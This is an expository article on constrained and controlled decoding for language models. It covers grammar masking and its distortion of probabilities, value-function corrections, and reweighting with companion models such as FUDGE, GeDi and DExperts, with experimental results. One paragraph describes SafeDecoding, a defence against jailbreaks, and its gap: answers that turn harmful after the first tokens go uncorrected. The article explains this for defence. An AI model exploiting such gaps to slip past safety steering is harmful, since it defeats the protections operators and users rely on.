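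The derivation also applies beyond grammars, because "valid" can mean any property that a finished text has or lacks, such as containing no dangerous instructions. Reweighting "water", "vinegar" and "soap" by a companion's safety scores uses the same formula with estimated values. No parser can compute the value for a rule about danger, so a model has to learn it from examples. These are harder to get than examples for a grammar, because a parser can label any number of finished texts without error, but a person or another model has to judge which texts are dangerous. A mask can still keep the output valid under a grammar when an estimate is wrong, but it can't enforce a rule about meaning.

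### How large the distortion gets

Total variation measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The total variation between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. In the five-bit example it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

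Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distance between masking and the global target for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. ("Future validity" is their name for the value function.) In one test, which used the 988 strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long and up to three levels deep, the total variation distance was 0.996 out of a maximum of 1.

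This number needs careful interpretation because Qwen3-8B almost never writes a string of bare brackets without a mask. In a second run with exact values and a gap of 0.99995, the global target put nearly all its probability on ending immediately, which is valid because the empty string counts as balanced. Conditioning the generator correctly would therefore make it almost always return nothing, which few users would prefer to the masked output. The global target preserves the generator's relative probabilities among valid texts, but these can be a useless guide when all valid texts are very unlikely.

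The JSON tests are closer to ordinary use. Nie and colleagues took five small formats for which they could list every valid string, and computed both distributions from Qwen3-8B's probabilities.

| JSON format | Valid strings | Total variation | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from about 9% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | Type "b" rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
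| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | Probability shifts between fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | The favorite path changes from metrics to api |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | True with code 000 rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

A program that reads the status field would see three times as many errors as the generator's own probabilities imply. With different prompt wordings, the gap on the four smallest formats still averaged 0.405. These formats are much smaller than most real schemas, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two distributions gives more accurate answers. It does show that forbidding tokens one at a time can produce valid objects at different rates than the generator's own probabilities would.

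Speculative decoding doesn't fix this distortion, because when a mask is applied, it preserves the masked distribution. Across 33 combinations of model and grammar, Nie and colleagues found that the sampled outputs were within 0.007 of what masking should produce.

### Why engines don't just compute the value

For a simple enough generator, the exact value can be computed quickly. Nie and colleagues tried strings of 30 bits with at most 15 ones, generated by a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.7. With masking, the ones run out too early and the remaining bits are forced to be zeros, so the total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.909. Over 600 million strings are valid, but the value depends only on the position and the number of ones so far, so a table of 496 entries is enough, and building it took less than a millisecond. The correction lowers the probability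 of starting with a 1 from 0.7 to 0.482.

Unlike a coin's probabilities, however, a language model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so two prefixes that put the parser in the same state can have very different values. In general, the only sure way to compute the value is to run the generator through every possible continuation, which is feasible for a list of 24 JSON strings but not for a free-text field.

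Nie and colleagues prove that computing the value exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even if the generator picks every symbol uniformly at random. #P is a class of counting problems, and a fast method for its hardest members would also solve every problem in the better-known class NP. The proof uses the value to count the strings of length $n$ that a grammar with $k$ symbols accepts, a problem known to be #P-complete. Under the uniform generator, the value of a first symbol is the number of accepted strings that begin with it, divided by $k^{n-1}$. Multiplying each value by $k^{n-1}$ and adding the results gives the total count, so a fast way to compute values would also be a fast way to count. This is a worst-case result, and particular grammars can be much easier.

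Approximate values can still help, and Nie and colleagues give a bound on the damage. If the estimate is off by at most $\delta$ for every legal token, and the average value of the legal tokens under masking is $\bar V$, larger than $\delta$, then the next-token distribution satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\delta}{\bar V - \delta}$$

With $\bar V = 0.5$ and errors of up to 0.05, the total variation distance is at most 0.11. With $\bar V = 0.06$, the same errors give a bound of 5, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. Estimates therefore have to be most accurate where valid texts are rare. Errors at successive tokens can also add up over a whole text.

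A second bound uses relative error. If every estimate is within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true value, the distance is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, however small the values are. Overestimating every token's value by the same factor does no harm, because rescaling cancels the factor, so only the ratios between the candidates' estimates need to be accurate.

The estimate that needs the least computation adds up the probabilities of the legal tokens one step after the candidate, using the generator's current probabilities in place of the ones it would have after the candidate. On the bracket task with a toy generator, this reduced the total variation from 0.418 to 0.359, but it made the result worse on three of four toy JSON formats. Having the generator write eight trial continuations for each candidate reduced the total variation on the bracket task to 0.018 but required about 86 extra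 runs of the generator per token. With exact values from a complete list of strings, a speculative decoder running Qwen3-8B came within 0.017 of the target on average over the four smallest JSON formats, compared with 0.350 under a mask. Its speed fell from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second.

### Learning from forbidden branches

Generating whole texts and discarding invalid ones until one passes avoids this distortion, but it is slow. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* on test scripts for SQLite, a database program. Only two of the 500 scripts that Llama-3.1-8B generated were valid.

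Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the mask and improves the values over repeated drafts. As Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm, ASAp, starts with a value of 1 for every legal token. It records how much of the generator's probability was on forbidden tokens during each draft and subtracts that amount from the values of the earlier prefixes. In the five-bit example, half the probability is forbidden at each of four positions, so a single draft of 00000 lowers the value of a first 0 from 1 to 1/16, and every later draft has the right odds.

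Real grammars have many more branches, and ASAp learns only about those it has visited. It eventually converges on the target, but according to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, this can take thousands of drafts, and its estimates can be badly skewed until then. After 100 SQLite scripts, its output was further from the target than plain masking's. Li and colleagues, who developed AdapTrack, gave ASAp 2,000 drafts per problem on three sets of formal-language tasks, and it did no better than masking on average. Both evaluations come from teams with a competing method, though their results agree.

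ASAp's first draft is also no better than a masked one, because ASAp corrects the probabilities only for later drafts. AdapTrack corrects them within the same draft. When the mask removes `rank` after `matrix_`, AdapTrack recomputes the probabilities of the earlier tokens, and that of `matrix` drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different token, which would usually lead to `linalg`. Since `matrix` was first drawn with probability 60.46%, its overall probability is now exactly the revised 0.55%. If the mask had removed only a little probability, AdapTrack would nearly always continue without going back.

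Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack gives the right relative odds among the texts it has explored. But it assigns a value of 1 to prefixes it hasn't explored, so it isn't guaranteed to match the global target fully.

The main test of AdapTrack used 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The second version keeps these functions under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`, so a generator that learned the old name runs into the `matrix_rank` problem. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 7.2% of the new names correctly without a mask, 18.4% with one and 54.9% with AdapTrack. The researchers designed this test to provoke the distortion. On 1,000 real GitHub files that use the same functions, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. The gain was smaller on HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, where the generator solved 64.2% with a mask that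 enforced correct types and 69.2% with AdapTrack. AdapTrack ran the generator more often than masking did, by about 20% for the old function names and 60% for the new ones.

### Redrawing part of a finished text

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the value function altogether. Their method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that reach a difficult distribution through a series of small random changes. The program first writes a complete text under the mask. It then picks a position in that text, discards everything after it and writes a new ending, again under the mask. It replaces the old text $w$ with the new text $w'$ with probability

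$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(w')\,r(w \mid w')}{p(w)\,r(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

where $r(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ when the current text is $w$. The generator supplies $p$, and $r$ follows from the masked probabilities. The sum over all valid texts, which makes the global target so hard to compute, appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels.

The simplest variant redraws the whole text at each step. In the five-bit example, it proposes 00000 half the time and each string starting with 1 one time in 32. A move from 00000 to one of those strings is always accepted, but a move back is accepted only one time in 16, which offsets how often the mask proposes 00000. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% at the start to 27% after one step and 6.9% after five, compared with a target of 5.9%.

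Every intermediate text is valid, so the program can stop whenever it runs out of time. On grammar tasks from Park and colleagues' work, ten steps of this variant reduced the measured KL divergence (another measure of distance between distributions, zero when they are identical) to about a fifth of its level under masking. However, ten steps can require generating ten more texts.

The researchers also used the generated texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a tool that looks for bugs by running a program on many modified inputs. After an hour of fuzzing SQLite, the inputs from ten steps of their best variant had reached 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for inputs from masking and 29.9% for inputs from ASAp. Better fidelity may not fully explain the gain, because among the three variants they tried, those closer to the global target covered slightly less of the program.

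### Estimating the value with a small model

A program that uses the same grammar thousands of times can do most of the work for the correction in advance. Özgü and colleagues train a small model called SHIM to predict the value from information that the masking engine already has. They let the generator write 1,000 texts without a mask and record whether each one parses. For every token in these texts, the training data include the token, the parser's state and the state of the lexer, which tracks progress inside an unfinished grammar symbol. If the output so far is `(bv`, for example, the parser has processed only the bracket, but the lexer has narrowed the next symbol down to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of the predicted value to each legal token's logit, which has the same effect as multiplying the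 token's probability by that value.

In tests with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, a plain logistic regression came closer to the target distribution than masking did on 12 of them. Its average KL divergence was less than a quarter of masking's. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues think it is faster than masking because it avoids openings that force the generator into long endings. However, they capped ASAp at 100 drafts per grammar, well short of the thousands it may need.

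The results were more mixed on four SQL database queries. The regression improved on masking for three but did worse on the only query that joined two tables, where its divergence was 0.375 against 0.251 for masking. The method also depends on the generator writing enough valid texts unaided. Two in 500 SQLite scripts were valid, and at that rate a training set of 1,000 would contain about four valid examples. Because the small model's only inputs are the parser's and lexer's states, it gives the same value to prefixes that share those states, even when the generator would continue them in quite different ways.

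Ctrl-G, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a companion that imitates the generator rather than one that predicts validity. The companion is a hidden Markov model (HMM), an older and much simpler kind of language model. At each step it moves at random to one of a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token, with both choices depending only on the current state. The developers train it on text sampled from the generator, which is called distillation.

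An HMM is a poor writer, but its limited memory makes exact values computable, as with the biased coin. If a finite automaton expresses the rule, everything relevant about the future is contained in the HMM's hidden state $s$, the automaton's state $a$ and the number of tokens $n$ still to come:

$$V(s, a, n) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s) \sum_{v} P(v \mid s')\; V\big(s', \delta(a,v), n-1\big)$$

Here $\delta(a,v)$ is the automaton's state after token $v$. With no tokens left, the value is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. The program computes these values backwards from the end. During generation, it works out which hidden states fit the prefix. For each candidate token, it then averages the values of those states and multiplies the generator's probability by the result.

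The HMM doesn't depend on any particular rule, so one HMM can serve many automata, while SHIM needs a new fit for each grammar. But Ctrl-G requires training the HMM to imitate the generator's entire output, which Özgü and colleagues consider demanding. Its values are exact for the HMM but only approximate for the generator, so Ctrl-G doesn't converge on the global target however long it runs, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out. It also can't handle context-free grammars directly, which rules out the full SQL grammar and JSON with unlimited nesting.

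## Changing token probabilities with a second model's scores

Most rules that operators care about can't be written as a grammar. Suppose a shop's support assistant must not promise refunds. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the reply so far reads "I'm sorry to hear that. We will". The generator gives "refund" a probability of 0.5, "check" 0.3 and "replace" 0.2. Masking the word "refund" would work poorly because it would block "I can't promise a refund" and allow "you'll get your money back".

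A companion model can instead estimate how likely the finished reply is to contain no promise. Its estimates might be 0.1 after "refund", 0.9 after "check" and 0.6 after "replace", since a reply that offers to replace the kettle may well go on to offer the money back. Bayes' rule, derived in the last section, multiplies each token's probability by the corresponding estimate, which gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.12. These products add up to 0.44, the chance that the generator would have avoided the promise unaided. Dividing each product by 0.44 gives new probabilities of about 0.11, 0.61 and 0.27.

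Some methods get such scores from a model that predicts whether the finished text will have a certain property. Others compare two small language models, one trained on good text and the other on bad text.

### Predicting how the text will turn out

In FUDGE, the method by Yang and Klein, the companion is a classifier $B$ that estimates the probability of the property, and the rule is Bayes' rule as it stands:

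$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; B(\text{prefix} + v)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results to sum to one. To train $B$, the researchers take finished texts with a yes-or-no label and cut each one off after every token. Each fragment gets the label of the text it came from, so the opening words of a formal letter count as formal even if they could have begun a casual one. Earlier reweighting methods scored whether the text so far already had the property.

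A test on poetry shows the difference most clearly. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI, complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. They trained one small predictor for each requirement on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, and added the three log-probabilities to the generator's logits, which treats the requirements as independent. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the program could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

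Of the 154 completions, 44% met all three requirements. GPT-2 Medium alone never met all three, and a version fine-tuned for the task did so 21% of the time. The test was narrow, however, since Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time.

FUDGE can't guarantee that its output has the desired property, because its predictor is approximate. It also considers only the generator's 200 most likely tokens at each step, to save computation.

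### The best trade between value and closeness

Bayes' rule fixes how far the companion moves the odds. An operator who wants a gentler or stronger push needs a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the generator's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $p$ is the generator's next-token distribution and $q$ is the altered one. The logarithm is positive for tokens that are more likely under $q$ than under $p$ and negative for those that are less likely, and the sum weights each logarithm by the token's probability under $q$. The sum is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if a token has zero probability under $p$ but not under $q$. Unlike total variation, it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

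Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use this measure to derive a rule with an adjustable strength. They look for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$J(q) = \lambda \sum_v q(v)\,V(v) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $V(v)$ is short for the value of the prefix with $v$ added. The first term rewards a high expected value and the second penalizes distance from the generator. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. (Their version also subtracts the value of the current prefix, but that is the same for every $q$.)

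To solve this, define a candidate answer

$$q^*(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_u p(u)\,e^{\lambda V(u)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda V(v) = \log q^*(v) - \log p(v) + \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ makes the two $\log p(v)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$J(q) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $q = q^*$, where the divergence is zero. The best rule is to multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ and rescale. In code, this means adding $\lambda V$ to each logit.

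For the support assistant, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | refund | check | replace | Expected value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Among distributions with a KL divergence of 0.23 or less, the one for $\lambda = 2$ has the highest expected value. A larger $\lambda$ raises the expected value but moves the distribution further from the generator's.

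Bayes' rule changes the relative probability of two tokens according to the ratio of their values, while the exponential rule uses the difference. If one token has a value of 0.01 and another 0.001, Bayes' rule raises the first token's probability relative to the second's by a factor of ten, but the exponential rule with $\lambda = 2$ raises it by only about 2%. Bayes' rule also removes any token whose value is zero, which the exponential rule never does. The exponential rule becomes Bayes' rule if the score is $\log V$ and $\lambda$ is 1.

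The exponential rule is optimal for a single token, but not necessarily for the whole reply. The value function is calculated as if the generator will finish the text alone, although the companion will keep steering it. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective of RLHF. If a reply earns 1 for containing no promise and 0 otherwise, the RLHF objective requires multiplying each token's probability by $1 + V(e^\lambda - 1)$, where $\lambda$ is the $1/\beta$ of the RLHF formula. With $\lambda = 2$, this gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.53 and 0.25. As $\lambda$ grows, these probabilities approach those of Bayes' rule, while the exponential rule would eventually write "check" every time.

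### Learning the values

The value is an average over all the ways the generator might finish a text, but each training example shows only one. FUDGE's training method still works because the errors average out over many examples. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a FUDGE predictor trained on the generator's own outputs converges to the same solution as one trained on the exact values. A predictor trained on letters written by people instead learns how people tend to finish a letter, which may differ from what the generator would do.

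They also propose a training method that doesn't need fresh samples from the generator, called CD-Q. It uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions:

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \sum_v p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; V(\text{prefix} + v)$$

In the refund example, the value of the reply up to "We will" is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. During training, the program computes this average from the scorer's current estimates and moves the scorer's output for the prefix towards it. At the end of a text, it uses the actual reward instead. The training texts can come from anywhere, but the program needs the generator's probabilities to compute the averages. The reward can be a yes-or-no label or any other number with an upper limit, such as the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that the answer is safe.

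Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses almost the same rule. It adds $\beta\, r(\text{prefix} + v)$ to the logit of each token $v$ among the generator's most likely tokens, where $r$ is the output of a small reward model and $\beta$ sets the strength. The reward model is trained to predict a finished text's rating from each of its prefixes, with errors on longer prefixes weighted more heavily. It processes text from left to right, so it can cache its computations for the earlier text, as the generator does.

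ARGS, by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), skips this special training. It takes an ordinary reward model of the kind used for RLHF, which has learned from people's choices between complete answers, and scores each candidate by

$$\text{score}(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w\, r(\text{prefix} + v)$$

where LM is the generator's own score and $w$ is a weight. The program can pick the highest-scoring token or sample according to the scores. This is convenient for an operator who already has a reward model. But such a model has learned to compare complete answers, and nothing in its training determines what "We will refund" should score on its own. Its output for a fragment may be a poor estimate of how the finished answer would rate.

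### Language models as scorers

A classifier normally has to score each candidate token separately. A language model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at once, and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn these probabilities into classifications.

They fine-tune a small language model on labelled texts, each of which begins with a marker for its label, such as "positive" or "negative". During generation, the companion reads the text twice, once behind the desired marker $c$ and once behind its opposite $\bar c$. If a token is much more likely behind the desired marker, then by Bayes' rule it is evidence that the text belongs to the desired class. With $t$ tokens in the text, the program computes

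$$P(c \mid \text{prefix}+v) = \frac{P(c)\,P(\text{prefix}+v \mid c)^{s/t}}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar c\}} P(c')\,P(\text{prefix}+v \mid c')^{s/t}}$$

where $s$ is a number learned in training. Dividing by $t$ makes the method more reliable on texts of different lengths. The generator's new probabilities are

$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; P(c \mid \text{prefix}+v)^{\omega}$$

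The exponent $\omega$ sets how strongly the class probability affects each token, and the recommended value is 30. At that value, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gets 34 times the boost of one with 0.8, a much stronger effect than Bayes' rule would give. GeDi also removes some low-scoring tokens.

Training only on next-token prediction doesn't produce the best classifiers, so Krause and colleagues train the companion on two losses together, one for predicting the next token and one for identifying the label of the whole text. In their tests, a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 companion steered the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

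Comparing two markers also reduces the influence of the companion's training topic. A model fine-tuned on film reviews tends to turn everything it writes into a film review, but the word "cinematic" becomes more likely after both markers, so the effect largely cancels in the comparison. Krause and colleagues used a companion trained on film reviews to give passages from books a positive or negative tone, and the results still read like books, whereas the same companion failed to produce booklike text when it wrote by itself.

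GenARM, which Xu, Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to human preferences. The companion $\pi_r$ is an autoregressive reward model, meaning a language model that assigns a reward to each token. The reward for a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens. The developers train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred one in each pair gets the higher total. During generation, the program samples from

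$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\;\pi_r(v \mid \text{prefix})^{1/\beta}$$

with a smaller $\beta$ giving the companion more influence. Preference data still consist of complete answers, as for the reward model in ARGS, but the training now produces a separate score for every token.

### Contrasting an expert with an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dispense with classification. They fine-tune one small language model, the expert, on text with the desired property and another, the anti-expert, on text without it. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the generator, the expert and the anti-expert, the next-token distribution is

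$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

or, in terms of probabilities,

$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix}) \left(\frac{p^+(v \mid \text{prefix})}{p^-(v \mid \text{prefix})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For the support assistant, the expert might learn from approved replies and the anti-expert from replies that promised refunds. Suppose the expert gives "refund", "check" and "replace" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratios of expert to anti-expert probability are 1/3, 2.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the generator's probabilities become 0.14, 0.62 and 0.25, and with $\alpha = 2$ they become 0.02, 0.79 and 0.19.

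Both small models have learned from whole texts, so an innocent word that often leads to something bad is more likely under the anti-expert, even though neither model predicts how the reply will end. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the toxic anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his", although neither word is offensive.

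A token that makes no sense in context can also have a high ratio, because both small models may give it a probability near zero. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues first use nucleus sampling to discard tokens with a low probability under the generator, and apply the contrast only to the rest.

DExperts and GeDi both compare two conditional language models, but they behave differently once a text is clearly in one class. Suppose the text so far favors the desired class by 1,000 to 1. A token that is three times as likely in the undesired class reduces these odds to 333 to 1, which lowers the probability of the desired class from 0.999 to 0.997. GeDi uses Bayes' rule, so it would hardly penalize the token without its length correction and large exponent. DExperts doesn't use the accumulated odds. With $\alpha = 1$, it divides the token's probability by three before rescaling.

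Proxy-tuning, by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), uses the same formula with $\alpha = 1$ to imitate fine-tuning. The expert is a small model that has been through ordinary instruction tuning, and the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + z^{\text{tuned}} - z^{\text{untuned}}\big)$$

The change in the small model's logits after fine-tuning represents what it learned. The program adds this change to the logits of a much larger generator, without needing to change the generator's weights. Both versions of the small model and the generator need the same vocabulary.

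SafeDecoding, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks, contrasts the generator with a safer copy of itself. The developers fine-tune the copy on refusals of harmful requests. The program then interpolates the probabilities rather than the logits:

$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + \alpha\,\big(p^{\text{safe}}(v \mid \text{prefix}) - p(v \mid \text{prefix})\big)$$

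With $\alpha$ above 1, this goes further than the safe copy would. The rule covers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and the program applies it only to the first few tokens of the answer. The reasoning is that the opening words usually determine whether the model refuses or complies, and that even under a jailbreak, the start of a refusal is often still among the likely tokens. After those tokens, the generator runs without the second model, so the quality of ordinary answers should drop little. But if an answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later, the method doesn't correct it.

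### The DExperts experiments

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts mainly on toxicity, using GPT-2 Large as the generator. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 public comments that at least half of the human annotators considered toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator considered toxic. They then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier.

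The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives the perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, here GPT-2 XL. A lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent writing.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
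| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM, an older method, uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the generator's hidden states. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on only 1,000 prompts. In the "anti-expert only" version, the generator serves as the expert.

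The smallest companion models, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity as much as the largest, with 774 million, but the text was less fluent. Training the anti-expert on only about 650 comments was enough to lower toxicity to about GeDi's level. DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reweighting these reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

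Human raters saw a smaller difference. In paired comparisons on 120 prompts, they judged DExperts less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they did GPT-2. These comparisons used two samples per prompt, while the table counts the worst of 25, so the two results don't contradict each other.

For a second test, Liu and colleagues trained the companions on fewer than 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews and set $\alpha$ to 3.2. They chose neutral prompts that GPT-2 Large continued positively half the time. DExperts raised the share of positive continuations to 94.5%, compared with 86.0% for GeDi, and reversing the sign of $\alpha$ lowered it to 3.8%. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, DExperts raised the share to only 36.4%. Using only the negative anti-expert was less effective, with 60.7% positive continuations on neutral prompts and 4.4% on negative ones.

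### The controlled-decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the generator and as the starting point for their scorers. They compared controlled decoding with three methods that train the generator: PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, and DPO and IPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also compared it with best-of-K, which generates K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured how much each method improved the answers for a given KL divergence from the original generator.

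They also tried the scorer on blocks of tokens. In this version, the program drafts K short continuations, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats from there.

The simplest task was to write longer replies to Reddit conversations, a convenient test because a program can measure length exactly. Reweighting token by token gave a better trade-off than DPO or IPO. Choosing among six blocks at a time did better still and matched best-of-K with 50 complete answers. A scorer trained with FUDGE's method worked about as well for single tokens but much worse for blocks, probably because its predictions were noisier.

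Reweighting did much less to make answers helpful and harmless, which operators of a chatbot would care about. For this second task, the researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's data about which answers people found more helpful and harmless, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the outputs. Token-by-token control improved little on the baselines. Choosing among blocks helped substantially but fell short of best-of-K.

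Inaccurate scorers may explain this. Given two finished answers, they picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them and 50% for guessing. The exponential rule gives the best trade-off only if the scorers' values are right, and a scorer that ranks finished answers poorly is unlikely to estimate the value of unfinished ones accurately.

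A scorer worked with two other PaLM 2 models that it hadn't seen in training, and block selection with them performed about as well as best-of-K. Training the generator with DPO first reduced the number of blocks needed. Choosing among 8 then gave about the same result as choosing among 32 with the original generator. Operators can also combine several scorers without retraining anything. When the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness led to longer answers, the researchers added a length penalty, which kept the answers shorter but lost some of the improvement.

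Mudgal and colleagues caution that alignment techniques gave inconsistent results on safety in their experiments, and that anyone applying them to safety problems should take extreme care.

### A like-for-like comparison

Developers usually choose their own prompts and classifiers to test these methods, which makes the published percentages hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. Each system had to write texts with a given sentiment, topic or set of keywords, depending on what it supported. For sentiment and topic, the score was the share of texts with the required property, averaged over three classifiers.

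| System | How it controls the text | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Fine-tuning | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | Reweighting | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Instruction in the prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Instruction in the prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | Gradients from a classifier | 73.8% | 72.1% (science only) |
| DExperts | Reweighting | 50.4% | not tested |

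DExperts scored 50.5% on the neutral prompts for which Liu and colleagues had reported an average of 95.4% over both directions. But Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists $\alpha$ as 0.0, while the original experiments used 3.2. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the expert and anti-expert from the DExperts formula, which leaves GPT-2 Large unsteered. GPT-2 continues neutral prompts positively about half the time, so without steering it would score about 50%. If Lorandi and Belz used the setting they list, they measured plain GPT-2, and the result is not evidence against DExperts.

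GeDi's result is more informative because tests by other researchers show that reweighting can control sentiment and topic. However, the scores depend on which of three classifiers is used to judge the text. GeDi's success rate on sentiment was 97.6% with one classifier and 81.0% with another. Prior CTG scored higher than GeDi with one of the three and lower with the other two.

Published scores were a poor guide to the scores Lorandi and Belz obtained. They could compare the two on the same prompts in eight cases, including the doubtful DExperts figure. Their score was lower than the published one in five cases and higher in three, and the correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The published scores therefore aren't enough to determine which of the two families of reweighting methods works better.

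Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. But for sentiment, asking Llama 2 for a positive or negative text worked almost as well as GeDi. Llama 2 and Falcon both date from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better, so specialized systems may have lost their advantage on topics too. A second model is more useful when the generator doesn't follow the instruction, as under a jailbreak. The comparison didn't test such cases. It didn't cover toxicity or safety, use human judges, or include FUDGE, controlled decoding, GenARM or SafeDecoding.

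### Side effects

Strong steering can make the text less fluent, because it favors tokens to which the generator assigned lower probabilities. In Yang and Klein's couplets, average perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9, and a grammar classifier's score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. With DExperts, a larger $\alpha$ gave more control over sentiment and toxicity but steadily worsened perplexity.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of this loss of fluency, since good writing can be unpredictable. In the sentiment tests by Lorandi and Belz, Falcon's outputs had an average perplexity of 1,911, yet they ranked among the more fluent on SLOR, a measure that corrects for rare words. On the toxicity task, human raters found DExperts about as fluent as GPT-2, even though DExperts had higher perplexity. GeDi scored badly on both SLOR and perplexity, so its loss of fluency is probably real.

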